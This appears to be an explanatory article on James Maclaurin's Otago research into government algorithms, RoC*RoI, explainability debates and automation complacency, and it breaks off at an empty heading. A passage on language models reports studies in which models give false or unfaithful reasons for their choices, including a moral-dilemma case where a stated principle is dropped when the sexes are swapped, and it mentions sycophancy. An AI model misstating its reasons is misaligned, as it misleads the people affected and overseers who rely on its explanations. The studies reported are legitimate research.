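# James Maclaurin on AI, accountability and public policy in New Zealand

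## Maclaurin's work on AI and the government algorithms that prompted it

James Maclaurin is a professor of philosophy at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand, and the director of its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy. Since 2017 he has worked with colleagues in law, computer science and philosophy on software that helps governments make decisions about people, such as which prisoners should get a place on a rehabilitation programme or which accident claims need a second look. They ask what explanation the state owes the people affected, whether human oversight really protects them, and who should check the software. Such tools predate the debate about them, as New Zealand's prison and probation service began building one in 1995 and had it in general use by 2001.

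### From biodiversity to public policy

Maclaurin came to AI from the philosophy of biology. His University of Otago profile lists a master's thesis on information in evolution (Victoria University of Wellington, 1994) and a doctoral thesis on the metaphysics of biodiversity (Australian National University, 1998). He wrote *What is Biodiversity?* (2008) with the philosopher Kim Sterelny, and has published on innateness, fitness and how far evolutionary principles apply outside biology, for example in economics. His listed work on computing begins in 2015 with the first of several papers on evolutionary algorithms, programs that search for solutions by a process modelled on natural selection. A year later he co-authored his first listed work on public policy, an analysis of a tobacco industry campaign against standardised cigarette packets.

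Maclaurin's work on AI began in earnest in January 2017, when Otago announced the Artificial Intelligence and Law in New Zealand Project. He led it jointly with Colin Gavaghan, a professor of law, and Alistair Knott, a computer scientist. Its funder provided up to $432,217, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Now is the time to rethink work in Aotearoa* (2021). The first phase dealt with government, the second with employment. In the first phase's report, Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues' *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019), the researchers say they thought regulating Google and Facebook was more urgent. They started with government because a small country can change its own departments fairly quickly, while rules for multinational firms depend on international agreement, and because governments and these firms use much the same techniques.

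In September 2017 all three discussed a risk-prediction system at the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that handles claims for accidental injury, on Radio New Zealand. By April 2018 the group was publicly calling for a watchdog over such systems, and the following month the government announced a formal relationship with the group's new centre. Explaining this in the University of Otago's *AI rules and realities*, Maclaurin said people in government departments had been signalling that "they want New Zealand to be getting this right".

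That article names Maclaurin and Gavaghan as co-directors, and the undated DX Talks podcast page *New Zealand's AI Landscape* also calls Maclaurin a co-director. The co-director title is out of date. Gavaghan now holds a chair at the University of Bristol, and in July 2026 the centre's University of Otago page listed Maclaurin as sole director and Gavaghan as a member of the steering committee.

### Predictive algorithms and deep learning

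"Artificial intelligence" is a poor legal category because it has no agreed definition. Gavaghan and colleagues therefore focused more narrowly on predictive algorithms, which use data on past cases to estimate an unknown outcome in a given case. The outcome can be anything the user cannot measure directly, whether or not it lies in the future.

Their simplest example estimates a person's weight from their height. The modeller collects a training set of people whose height and weight are known, plots them on a graph, and finds the line with the smallest overall error. That line gives an estimated weight for any height, including heights that nobody in the training set had. This is linear regression, a technique from the early nineteenth century, and under the definition above it belongs in the same class as the newest machine learning. Maclaurin and his co-authors wanted a definition that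 covers both, because rules that already govern old statistical models may then extend to new ones.

The definition also leaves out some tools, as they admit. Since 2007, New Zealand police have used a tick-box form called the Youth Offending Risk Screening Tool. An officer adds up the answers to get a risk score. The form uses no training data, so it is not a predictive algorithm. Yet when the National Party proposed before the 2017 election to use it in choosing young offenders for "boot camps", critics made the same complaints that people make about AI. Several of its questions were proxies for ethnicity, and others counted the conduct of a teenager's family and friends against the teenager. Maclaurin and his co-authors concluded that, for such problems, regulation should depend on the harm a tool can do rather than the technique it uses.

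Technique does matter for opacity, which means that outsiders cannot follow how a decision-maker reaches its decisions. A patient person can follow a regression model or a single decision tree. The first is a short list of inputs, with a number for how much each one counts, and the second is a chain of if-then questions.

A neural network is harder to interpret. It consists of layers of simple units, joined by links with adjustable weights. Training starts with random weights. The program feeds in a known case, compares the network's output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves to the next case. Backpropagation, a method that David Rumelhart and colleagues made prominent in 1986, makes it possible to adjust the weights of the "hidden" layers between input and output. Networks with many hidden layers, known as deep networks, became practical around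 the turn of the century as computing power grew. They are often the most accurate models available, but what they learn from the data is spread across so many weights that reading the weights explains nothing. Neither an official who relies on such a system nor the programmers who built it can trace how it got from the facts of a case to its output.

Complexity is only one source of opacity. COMPAS, a risk tool that courts and prisons across the United States use, rests on fairly conventional statistics, but its manufacturer keeps the details as a trade secret. The best-known New Zealand tools were not deep networks either. ACC's automated claims system, announced in 2018, uses logistic regression, which ACC said it chose partly for transparency. The system can approve a claim or pass it to a member of staff, but it cannot decline one. Concern about black-box systems therefore came somewhat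 before their arrival in New Zealand. Gavaghan and colleagues' example of long-established practice is a tool that a patient reader could check by hand.

### RoC*RoI, a risk score for offenders

The Department of Corrections built RoC*RoI with statisticians at the University of Canterbury. The name gives the formula. In the explanatory notes to the 

The asterisk in RoC*RoI means "multiplied by", so the score is the risk of reconviction times the risk of imprisonment. If an offender's estimated chance of a new conviction is 0.8, and the estimated chance that it would bring a prison sentence is 0.5, the score is 0.4.

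The program makes its estimates by logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts that total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Gavaghan and colleagues list 22 inputs for the reconviction half. They include the logarithm of the time a person has spent out of prison since the age of 13, the time between the two most recent sentences, the number of past sentences, the seriousness of past offences, any offence before the age of 13, and sex. Most inputs have separate versions for men and women.

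The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *2.5 Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis* illustrates the effect of the first of those inputs with a 22-year-old who has spent five years in custody and may carry the same high risk as an 18-year-old who has spent one. Their risk can be the same because each has had four years at liberty since turning 13.

The score ranges from 0 to 0.99. According to the New Zealand Department of Corrections' *4.7 Risk of Re-offending*, about 50 of every 100 people who score 0.5 are expected to be back in prison within five years. In *Assessing risk of re-offending*, written in February 2021, Peter Johnston, the department's head of research, describes how the scores were classified and used. Scores below 0.3 counted as low risk and scores of 0.7 or more as high. Staff used them to plan sentences and choose people for rehabilitation programmes, and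 could override a score if they gave sound reasons. The Parole Board weighed the score with other evidence when it considered release.

Sources disagree about whether judges see the scores. Gavaghan and colleagues, citing a 2009 departmental paper, say pre-sentence reports to judges have included them. Johnston says sentencing judges do not receive them and considers this a safeguard, because a high score could otherwise lead to a longer sentence, which could then raise the next score. Both may be right if practice changed after 2009, but Johnston mentions no change.

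The tool's developers had fitted it to people convicted in 1983, 1988 and 1993, and sentencing law later changed. Its predictions remained accurate for released prisoners but became much less accurate for people on community sentences. In a group of 100 people on community sentences with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the model predicted that about 45 would go to prison within five years, and roughly half that number did. The department refitted the weights to the histories of some 40,000 people. Johnston thinks the old scores are unlikely to have caused injustice, because at worst someone had to attend a programme they did not need. But this is the department's judgement of its own tool, and an unneeded programme is still a burden on the person who must complete it.

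RoC*RoI does not use ethnicity as an input. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, nevertheless found in 2005 that the department had breached Treaty principles by failing to consult Māori adequately while developing the tool. It did not find that the tool's operation had caused prejudice. Neither the drift nor the lack of consultation was related to any difficulty in understanding how the tool works.

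### The publications and who wrote them

Most of the philosophical argument is in two journal papers from 2019. "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making" examines whether people demand more openness of algorithms than of human officials, and "Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" is about how people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. The case for an independent regulator is in the government report of the same year. Maclaurin also represented New Zealand's Royal Society Te Apārangi on an expert group of the Australian Council of Learned Academies. That group's 2019 report, *The Effective and Ethical Development of Artificial Intelligence*, is broader, covering the workforce, education, human rights and regulation in Australia.

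MIT Press published *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* in February 2021 and a paperback edition in December 2025. On Penguin's page for the book (2025), the publisher describes it as a concise overview of the moral, political, legal and economic implications of AI. The book first explains what AI is and has chapters on transparency, responsibility and liability, control, algorithms in government, and oversight and regulation. It also covers bias, privacy, political manipulation and the workplace.

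Reviewers liked the book, with reservations. Brian Clegg, reviewing it on popsciencebooks (*A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), found it balanced and important but "a bit of a trudge" in places, and doubted that the style suited a general audience. Reimer (2021), on a London School of Economics blog, praised its clarity but thought it covered its topics too thinly. He complained that the chapter on government identifies a problem, offers cases and concludes that society should think carefully. Rao, who disagreed most sharply, noted in *Friend or foe?* (2021) how much the book shares with its authors' academic papers and was "largely unconvinced" by its comparison of neural networks with human minds, since judges often do explain their verdicts.

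The project's second phase produced *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand* in May 2021, with 25 recommendations according to *James Maclaurin*, a page in the online policy archive APO. The report distinguishes AI that works alongside people and makes them more productive from AI that takes over the valuable tasks and pushes workers into low-paid ones. It does not predict which will prevail, and looks for measures that would help in either case. It considers a shorter working week the most promising, with a state subsidy in jobs such as nursing and manufacturing so that pay would not fall. It also recommends government support for local AI companies, and examines AI in hiring, workplace surveillance and which conversations with clients a chatbot should handle. The report appeared eighteen months before ChatGPT, and AI since then has borne out its premise that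 the technology saves labour. As of 2026, it is still unclear who will keep the gains, and whether they will go to New Zealanders or to large foreign companies, a question Maclaurin raised in the New Zealand Law Foundation's announcement.

Nearly all of this is joint work. John Zerilli, the project's postdoctoral fellow, is first author of both journal papers, followed by Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan. Gavaghan is first author of both New Zealand reports. The library catalogue lists *A citizen's guide to artificial intelligence* as by Zerilli "with" six others, including Danaher and Maclaurin. Maclaurin is fifth of seven authors on the Australian report. Author order does not show who contributed which ideas, but his university profile lists no scholarly book, article or report on AI that he wrote alone.

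Maclaurin's solo work is mostly spoken or popular, including interviews, a piece on myths about AI and jobs, and talks to members of Parliament, one of them in June 2023 on data governance "in the age of ChatGPT". In a 2019 seminar called "Why Work?", which the University of Otago lists among the centre's activities, he contrasted current fears of losing work with Bertrand Russell's claim that the world does far too much of it. The talk leans towards working less, as does the shorter week recommended in the jobs report twenty months later, but that does not make the recommendation his. He was cautious about regulation when the centre opened, saying it is "very hard to have simple rules" that suit every use of AI.

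## What explanation an automated decision owes people

An offender with a high RoC*RoI score could in principle find out how much each input added to it, which nobody could do with a deep network. In 2018 a House of Lords committee concluded that no AI system should make decisions with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can explain them fully, even if this requirement delays useful systems. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues objected that nobody asks this much of judges or officials. Maclaurin and his co-authors support a right to an explanation, but disagree with the committee about what kind should satisfy it.

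### The double-standard argument

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. When officials give reasons for a decision, the reasons do not reveal the mental process that produced it.
2. Courts and the public nevertheless accept such reasons as a justification.
3. Algorithms that make or support these decisions do the same kind of work.
4. Reasons of the same kind should therefore be enough from an algorithm, and a demand to see its inner workings as well is a double standard.

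Maclaurin and his co-authors support the first step with examples from psychology and the courts. A lender may turn down a scruffy applicant on a first impression and sincerely give a different reason. Research finds that pre-trial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways, however hard they try to be impartial. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for support. Even when a sentencing judge states the weight given to each factor, nobody can see how the judge arrived at those weights. Appeal courts also seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest.

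The middle steps depend on the purpose of giving reasons, which is to justify an action to someone else. A few sentences about the decisive factor usually do this better than a long technical account. Maclaurin and his co-authors think this holds for a parole board as much as for a couple deciding whether to buy a car. The board has more rules to follow, but its reasoning has the same form.

The argument conflates whether a decision was right with why it was made, and a rejected applicant may want to know either. A stated reason can show that a decision was right even if it isn't the real reason for it. If a bank cites an applicant's low income but the lender actually refused the loan because of the applicant's clothes, the refusal may be unfair even if the low income could justify it. Maclaurin and his co-authors concede that an explanation can be useful without being true. How much this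 matters depends on how often the stated reasons for human and machine decisions are false.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting what something does. From the physical stance, one treats it as matter and applies physics and chemistry. From the design stance, one relies on how it is built to work. Dennett's example is a small child who can operate a video recorder without understanding its electronics, because the child knows what the buttons should do. From the intentional stance, one explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. For example, Mary stays in on Saturday night because she wants to buy a home and believes she spent too much last week. A complete description of her neurons would be far longer and would not help a friend understand why she stayed in.

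Maclaurin and his co-authors place the justification of public decisions at the intentional level. A sentencing judge explains a decision as Mary does, by reporting beliefs, but has more of them to report, about the law and about the offender. Such explanations are selective and answer a contrastive question, such as why the judge chose prison over a fine. They are also part of a conversation, in which a speaker should leave out whatever the listener does not need. The inner workings of a neural network belong to the design level, and judges have never been required to explain their own decisions at that level.

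The authors think one can take the intentional stance towards any system, including software, whose internal representations change according to formal rules, and they leave open whether beliefs are real even in people. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) doubts that the stance suits present algorithms, since many people hold that these have no intentional level. The doubt has some force, because the proposal's main example of an intentional explanation from a machine is a list of the weights it gave to different factors, and a weight is a number in a mechanism. But the proposal doesn't depend on Dennett's label. It requires only that an applicant can learn about as much from a list of weights as from an official's reasons.

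### Four ways to explain an insurance premium

The paper borrows an example from a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, who identified four styles of explanation. In the example, an insurer's model denies a driver the cheapest tier of car insurance. The details suggest the driver is a woman in her thirties with 17 years' driving experience.

An *input influence* explanation lists the factors in a prediction and how strongly each one affected it. The driver's age and experience greatly reduced her predicted chance of an accident (three minus signs each), and keeping to the speed limit reduced it a little (one minus). Her monthly mileage raised it a little (one plus) and her night trips raised it more (two pluses), so she can see that night driving counts most against her.

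A *demographic* explanation gives the share of similar people who qualified for the cheapest tier: 29% of women, 31% of drivers aged 30 to 39, 35% of drivers with her experience, 26% of regular night drivers and 15% of drivers who had been in one accident that was not their fault. She cannot tell from these figures which fact decided her own case.

A *case-based* explanation describes a similar customer. In one example, that customer is Claire, who was 38, had driven for 18 years, covered 850 miles a month, made a quarter of her trips at night and sometimes broke the speed limit. She had an accident the following year. The explanation is easy to follow, but the driver who receives it may reasonably ask why she should pay for Claire's accident.

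A *sensitivity* explanation describes what would have changed the result, which gives her a target that the other styles do not. She would have qualified if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night, or driven at most 700 miles a month.

Maclaurin and his co-authors think all four styles are at the right level, especially input influence and sensitivity. They compare the input influence style to a judge's remarks on sentence. A second program can produce such explanations without examining the internal workings of the program that made the decision. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) describes one widely used method, LIME. It alters the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results close to the case in question. The weights in that model serve as the explanation.

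The simple model only approximates the original, however, so it may be wrong about some cases. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that if an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. Rudin would rather use models that people can read directly, and thinks they are not always less accurate. When they are no less accurate, an agency does not have to choose between accuracy and openness, and much of the double-standard debate becomes unnecessary. ACC's regression may be such a case.

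### Bias, stakes and auditing

Maclaurin and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of bias when considering whether it is a good reason to ask more of machines than of people. Intrinsic bias lies in a decision-maker's own design or rules, or comes from inputs that have permanently changed them. Extrinsic bias comes from inputs that leave the design and rules unchanged, so correcting the information removes it. An employer who rejects someone because of a false reference, and reconsiders on learning the truth, shows only extrinsic bias. They argue that racial prejudice in people is often intrinsic because it is tied to fear and resists evidence. They think extrinsic bias is the bigger problem for machines but is easier to fix. For example, if a face-recognition system rejects Asian people's passport photographs because it classifies their eyes as closed, its developers can train it on more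 varied faces.

This classification is hard to reconcile with how machine learning works. The authors count a reoffending tool trained on records of discriminatory policing as extrinsically biased because, they say, the data do not affect its internal structure. But training changes a network's weights, which shape every later decision, so the bias looks intrinsic by the authors' own definition. Correcting one defendant's file will not remove it. Part of the contrast still holds, because developers can retrain a model more easily than anyone can reform a prejudiced official, but someone has to find the bias first.

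The authors do not think either kind of bias justifies stricter rules for machines, because people have both kinds too. The mathematical results showing that a risk score cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once also apply to people who follow structured rules.

In their view, the standard should depend on how much is at stake. Performance-based auditing, the more demanding kind, checks whether the decision-maker does the work well, through independent reviews, annual reports or published reasons. Accreditation-based auditing checks credentials, such as a degree for a person or a certificate issued before purchase for a machine. Parole decisions, medical screening and social work need both strong performance audits and certification, while accreditation may be enough for ranking web pages. In each case the same standard applies to people and machines.

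The authors answer several arguments for a stricter rule for machines. One is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court or a leader who sends troops to war can too, and that a wider effect simply means higher stakes. The reply is good in principle, but they concede a lot in practice, because the stakes will usually be higher for a model that handles a whole country's claims than for any one of the officials it replaces.

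Another argument is that nobody can punish an algorithm. The authors answer that punishment exists to counteract bad motives, which machines do not have. This answer fits a regression model better than a language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the reasons language models may give misleading accounts of their answers. The company that sells a system also has motives, even if the system does not.

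Committees and appeals also keep human decisions in check. Maclaurin and his co-authors reply that appeals are narrow and that groups often accept poor justifications. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue when the request included a reason, even the empty reason that the stranger had to make copies. They admit that a photocopier queue is very different from a high-level public committee. They add that if a committee is more transparent than one machine, it is also more transparent than one person.

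They do accept that if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people at some task, regulators could hold it to a standard that no person could meet. They do not extend this exception to explanations, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. But algorithms arguably can be, because an insurer can run its model on as many imaginary drivers as it likes, changing one fact each time, while an official cannot decide the same application afresh a thousand times. If that makes algorithms more transparent, the exception supports a higher standard for machines wherever someone can test an explanation by running the model again.

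### Three critics

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that some situations require more of algorithms than of people. They point out that when a technical detail makes an artefact malfunction, only a design-level explanation will make sense of what it did. Suppose a self-driving car brakes on an empty road. Learning that the car "believed" there was an obstacle helps little, since the engineers need to know what went wrong in the mechanism. Maclaurin and his co-authors could answer that passengers and engineers need different explanations, and that doctors also look for a mechanism when a brain injury changes someone's behaviour. But that answer works only if somebody has kept access to the mechanism. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing it, that people have a right to privacy and machines do not, which could justify examining machines more closely than people, even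 if both are equally opaque.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill accepts that people are as opaque as machines, but argues that what is hidden differs in ways that matter. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are similar from person to person, and fail in familiar ways. Those behind AI decisions vary with the system's data and goals, and change quickly. Hill's extreme example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips because that satisfies its instructions, which no human official would do. A more ordinary example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas an algorithm may find new ways to be racist and hide them better. On this view, holding AI to a stricter rule is not a double standard, because the same rule would apply to any people whose minds were as strange.

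The best reply is that danger is already part of the stakes, so an unpredictable system would face the stricter audit anyway. The paper-clip example also has little to do with a tool that only produces a risk score. But Hill's point about discrimination still stands. An auditor can check a human decision for known prejudices but does not know in advance what to look for in a new model. That is a reason to test the model's results across large groups of people, and individual explanations cannot replace such tests.

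Uwe Peters disputes the claim that people are as opaque as AI systems. He argues that when people give a reason, they commit themselves to it. A recruiter who rejects someone for lack of experience and then hires someone with no more will face criticism, so the recruiter has a reason to act consistently. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Peters cites experiments in which participants chose between photographs of faces, and researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one. Most participants did not notice and explained a choice they had not made. When they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. Explanations from a program such as LIME have no such effect on the model they describe. If an explanation lists a prisoner's age when the model used ethnicity, it stays wrong until a person corrects it.

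This difference is real but of limited value to the person affected. Someone rejected by a recruiter for a bad reason gains little if the recruiter follows a better one next year. A fixed model also needs no commitment to treat identical cases alike. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent, and noted in 2022 that no study had directly compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

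### How well people and language models explain their choices

Recent experiments weaken the first step of the double-standard argument, which is a claim about people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. Participants then stated how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared their answers with weights estimated from their choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Outside observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant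 did. Earlier studies usually found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, which examines how parents choose schools.

In these experiments, people reported their reasons more accurately than Maclaurin and his co-authors assumed. But the participants knew that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they could see every attribute. The experiments do not test whether a lender notices the effect of an applicant's clothes. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and an applicant cannot tell how accurately the official who wrote the letter reports their own reasons.

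In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues ran a similar test on the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character's preferences were a set of random weights that the models could learn only from the example choices. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 and 0.50. After the models were trained on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. That is close to the results for people, although Plunkett and colleagues pooled many decisions into one correlation, while Morris and colleagues averaged over individuals.

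Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a more practical test. If an explanation is true to how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models cases about health, business and ethics, and had other models predict the answers to slightly altered versions, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

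(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, gives a score of one third. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Most of this benefit did not depend on the model explaining its own answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 family averaged 35.9% with a model's own explanation and 31.7% with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Much of what looks like self-knowledge is therefore a plausible account that an outsider could also give. Maclaurin and his co-authors say something similar about people.

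Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men despite that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. However, when the models predicted people's incomes, changing race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, so the results do not show a general habit of hiding prejudice. Explanations were least helpful on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and most helpful on diabetes, at 43%.

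Officials often turn people down because something is missing, such as relevant experience. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this kind of reason on small open models that chose between short profiles of films or people. About 32% of the specific reasons were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. When the fact was really missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one run this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a run with three other models did not confirm the effect. Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that they more often correctly identify which change to a case would reverse their own answer, which is what a sensitivity explanation has to state. However, Mayne and colleagues found no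 clear benefit from size among the leading companies' models.

On this evidence, whether machines are as opaque as people depends on the task and the model. It is still fair to ask a machine for the kind of reasons an official gives. But Mayne and Rastogi caught false reasons by changing the facts and asking again, and an agency can do the same before it sends a machine's reasons to anyone.

### Opening government algorithms to the public

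Explanations are only one part of what people mean by transparency. Gavaghan and colleagues describe the others in their 2019 report, starting from accountability, a government's general willingness to answer for what it does, which has three branches. The first is responsibility, meaning moral blame and legal liability for harm. The second is inspectability, which covers where a tool came from (who built it, for what purpose, and on what terms the agency bought it) and how it works. How it works can mean the general type of model or the grounds for a particular decision, and in either case someone must be able to understand the answer. The third is accessibility, because an explanation may exist but be unavailable, as with COMPAS.

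The report repeats the double-standard argument, then demands that government algorithms be publicly inspectable "independently of commonsense explainability". At first sight this conflicts with the paper, which criticises official bodies for treating inspection of a system's "innards" as the ideal. The demand also holds machines to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose thought processes no department publishes.

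The two positions fit together if they concern different audiences. A driver who wants cheaper insurance needs a sensitivity explanation, not the code. A journalist or statistician who suspects that the insurer's explanations are false needs the model, or at least the means to test it. People can also ask to see the rules and guidance that a caseworker must follow, so public inspection has a human counterpart. The paper argues against the idea that an explanation to the person affected must reveal the system's inner workings, and the report does not require that. But equal treatment of people and machines does not by itself show that the public should see an algorithm's details, so the report goes further than the paper's argument supports. The report's own broad idea of accountability is a better reason for letting the public see those details.

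Organisations often resist disclosure by arguing that people will game the system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that this is an excuse in many cases, because disclosure makes gaming likely only in limited circumstances. For example, an offender who learns that past sentences raise their RoC*RoI score cannot change those sentences.

Inspecting a model is less useful when it is a deep network. Publishing its weights would meet the demand for openness, but almost nobody would learn anything from them. The public would learn more from the model's training data, its stated purpose and its error rates for different groups, and from being able to run test cases.

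## Trust in reliable machines and the limits of human oversight

Governments often promise human review of automated decisions as well as explanations of them. In the second of their 2019 journal papers, Maclaurin and his co-authors argue that this protection weakens as the machine improves, because people who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent or defer to it. They call this tendency the control problem, a name that other writers use for the different problem of controlling a superintelligent AI. With some exceptions, they advise against using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision until it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert.

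### Why people supervise good machines badly

The argument builds on "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. The main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator. Maclaurin and his co-authors distinguish four difficulties the operator faces.

One limit on human oversight is capacity. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and weigh them faster, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens. In high-frequency trading, many more trades may go through while someone is still diagnosing a fault. Another limit is attention, as Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Attitude is also a problem, because operators who have seen a system work many times assume that it will keep working. Finally, skills need to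 stay current, since a supervisor who once did the job by hand may be badly out of practice when the machine fails.

The paper concentrates on attitude, which Bainbridge mentioned only briefly. Later researchers distinguish automation complacency, which means no longer monitoring a system because one assumes it works, from automation bias, which means trusting its output over other evidence, including one's own senses. A caseworker who stops opening the files that a tool marks as low-risk is complacent. A caseworker who reads an alarming file but follows the low score anyway shows automation bias.

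Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that automation complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They also found some evidence that complacency is worse when people have other tasks to do by hand, because their attention goes to those tasks. Maclaurin and his co-authors attribute this to people's attitude rather than a failure of attention, since people neglect the automated task only if they think they can safely leave it alone, and become more watchful when the machine is less reliable.

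Most of this evidence comes from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control, where people often notice a failure quickly. An official who wrongly follows a risk score may never find out, so experience is less likely to correct misplaced trust. The paper has less evidence from government. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software helps caseworkers decide which calls to a child-welfare hotline to follow up, and Virginia Eubanks reported that caseworkers were tempted to change their own estimates of risk to match the model's. Gavaghan and colleagues recount that researchers at Auckland University of Technology developed the tool, originally for New Zealand. The minister responsible, Anne Tolley, refused to allow a trial and said that children should not be treated as "lab rats".

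### When a better machine does more harm

Improving a tool can make the final decisions worse. The share of decisions that go wrong is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the supervisor misses.

| Tool's error rate | Errors the supervisor misses | Decisions that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 80% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

The tool with a 5% error rate makes a quarter as many errors as the one with a 20% rate, yet twice as many wrong decisions get past the supervisor. This happens only if vigilance falls faster than the error rate. If the supervisor had missed 20% of the better tool's errors instead of 80%, only 1% of decisions would have been wrong. Maclaurin and his co-authors draw the curve without numbers, so an agency would have to measure where the danger peaks for its own staff and tool.

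Complacency no longer matters once a system passes what they call the better-than-human threshold, which lies beyond the peak. They think that automatic transmission in cars has passed it and that some software for predicting court cases is getting close. One such system correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court rulings, while a group of 83 legal experts correctly predicted 60%.

The paper sometimes equates this threshold with near-perfect reliability, but the court example shows that the two differ. Someone who blindly follows software that is wrong a quarter of the time will make fewer mistakes than the experts did, though an alert supervisor might have caught some of the software's mistakes. Complacency is therefore harmless only when the system is nearly perfect or when people could not have improved on its answers.

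A tool's average accuracy can also hide poor performance on some groups of cases. Gavaghan and colleagues note that COMPAS, the American risk tool, was about as accurate as human experts overall but very inaccurate for people with a history of violent offending. Staff who trust a tool for its general record are unlikely to notice such a gap, so an agency should check that the tool passes the threshold for each important group.

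### Three ways around the problem

Maclaurin and his co-authors do not think anyone can cure complacency, which they regard as a stubborn feature of human psychology. They suggest avoiding it by using a plainly imperfect tool, dividing the task, or waiting until the technology passes the threshold.

An obviously imperfect tool can help when it uses information that a person lacks. Maclaurin and his co-authors' main example is risk scores for offenders, which come from statistical models that draw on far more past cases than any judge can remember. The judge and the model answer the same question, so the judge has to stay involved. The authors warn that complacency may return unnoticed as such tools improve.

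Another weakness of this option is that people's vigilance depends on how reliable they believe a tool to be, so they do little checking of a poor tool with a good reputation, even though it makes frequent errors. The paper mentions a system in Washington, D.C. that ran for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, apparently because people assumed that somebody had validated it.

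A task can instead be divided between a person and a machine. If a decision has four parts, the person might decide three and leave the fourth to the machine. The person does not supervise or interfere with the machine's part and may not even see its result. At a border, for example, automatic gates check passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs do other work. The officers have something absorbing to do, and it is easier to find highly reliable software for a small task than for a whole decision.

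Dividing a task between a person and a machine does not by itself prevent complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings suggest that busy people may monitor a mostly reliable machine even less carefully than idle people do, so the machine must do its part better than a person would. If a person and a machine are about equally good at some part, they can pass it back and forth, as drivers do with cruise control, which keeps the person's skills fresh. Under strict separation, however, an officer who cannot see what the machine concluded cannot notice that it conflicts with something the traveller has just said. The authors accept this drawback because people who interfere with good software often add errors.

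Waiting for the threshold requires the least redesign, but it lets today's human errors continue. The wait may also be long for decisions that require discretion, where nobody agrees on what counts as an error.

Maclaurin and his co-authors are less hopeful about the usual remedies. Practice does not eliminate complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey thought training people to manage their attention might help, but Maclaurin's group knew of no study that confirmed this. Explicit briefings about the risks did not weaken automation bias, which casts doubt on the Wisconsin Supreme Court's requirement that sentencing judges receive written warnings about COMPAS. Adding a second reviewer may not help either, because people tend to make less effort when they share a monitoring task.

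Accountability has better support. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey did not consider the results conclusive. The finding also concerns bias, so it does not show whether accountability keeps people monitoring a system that rarely fails.

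Maclaurin and his co-authors also like the idea of planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them, although they say it needs more research. Because this secretly makes a good system less reliable, a benefits agency that tried it would need a way to withdraw each planted error before it affected a claimant.

### How ACC approves injury claims

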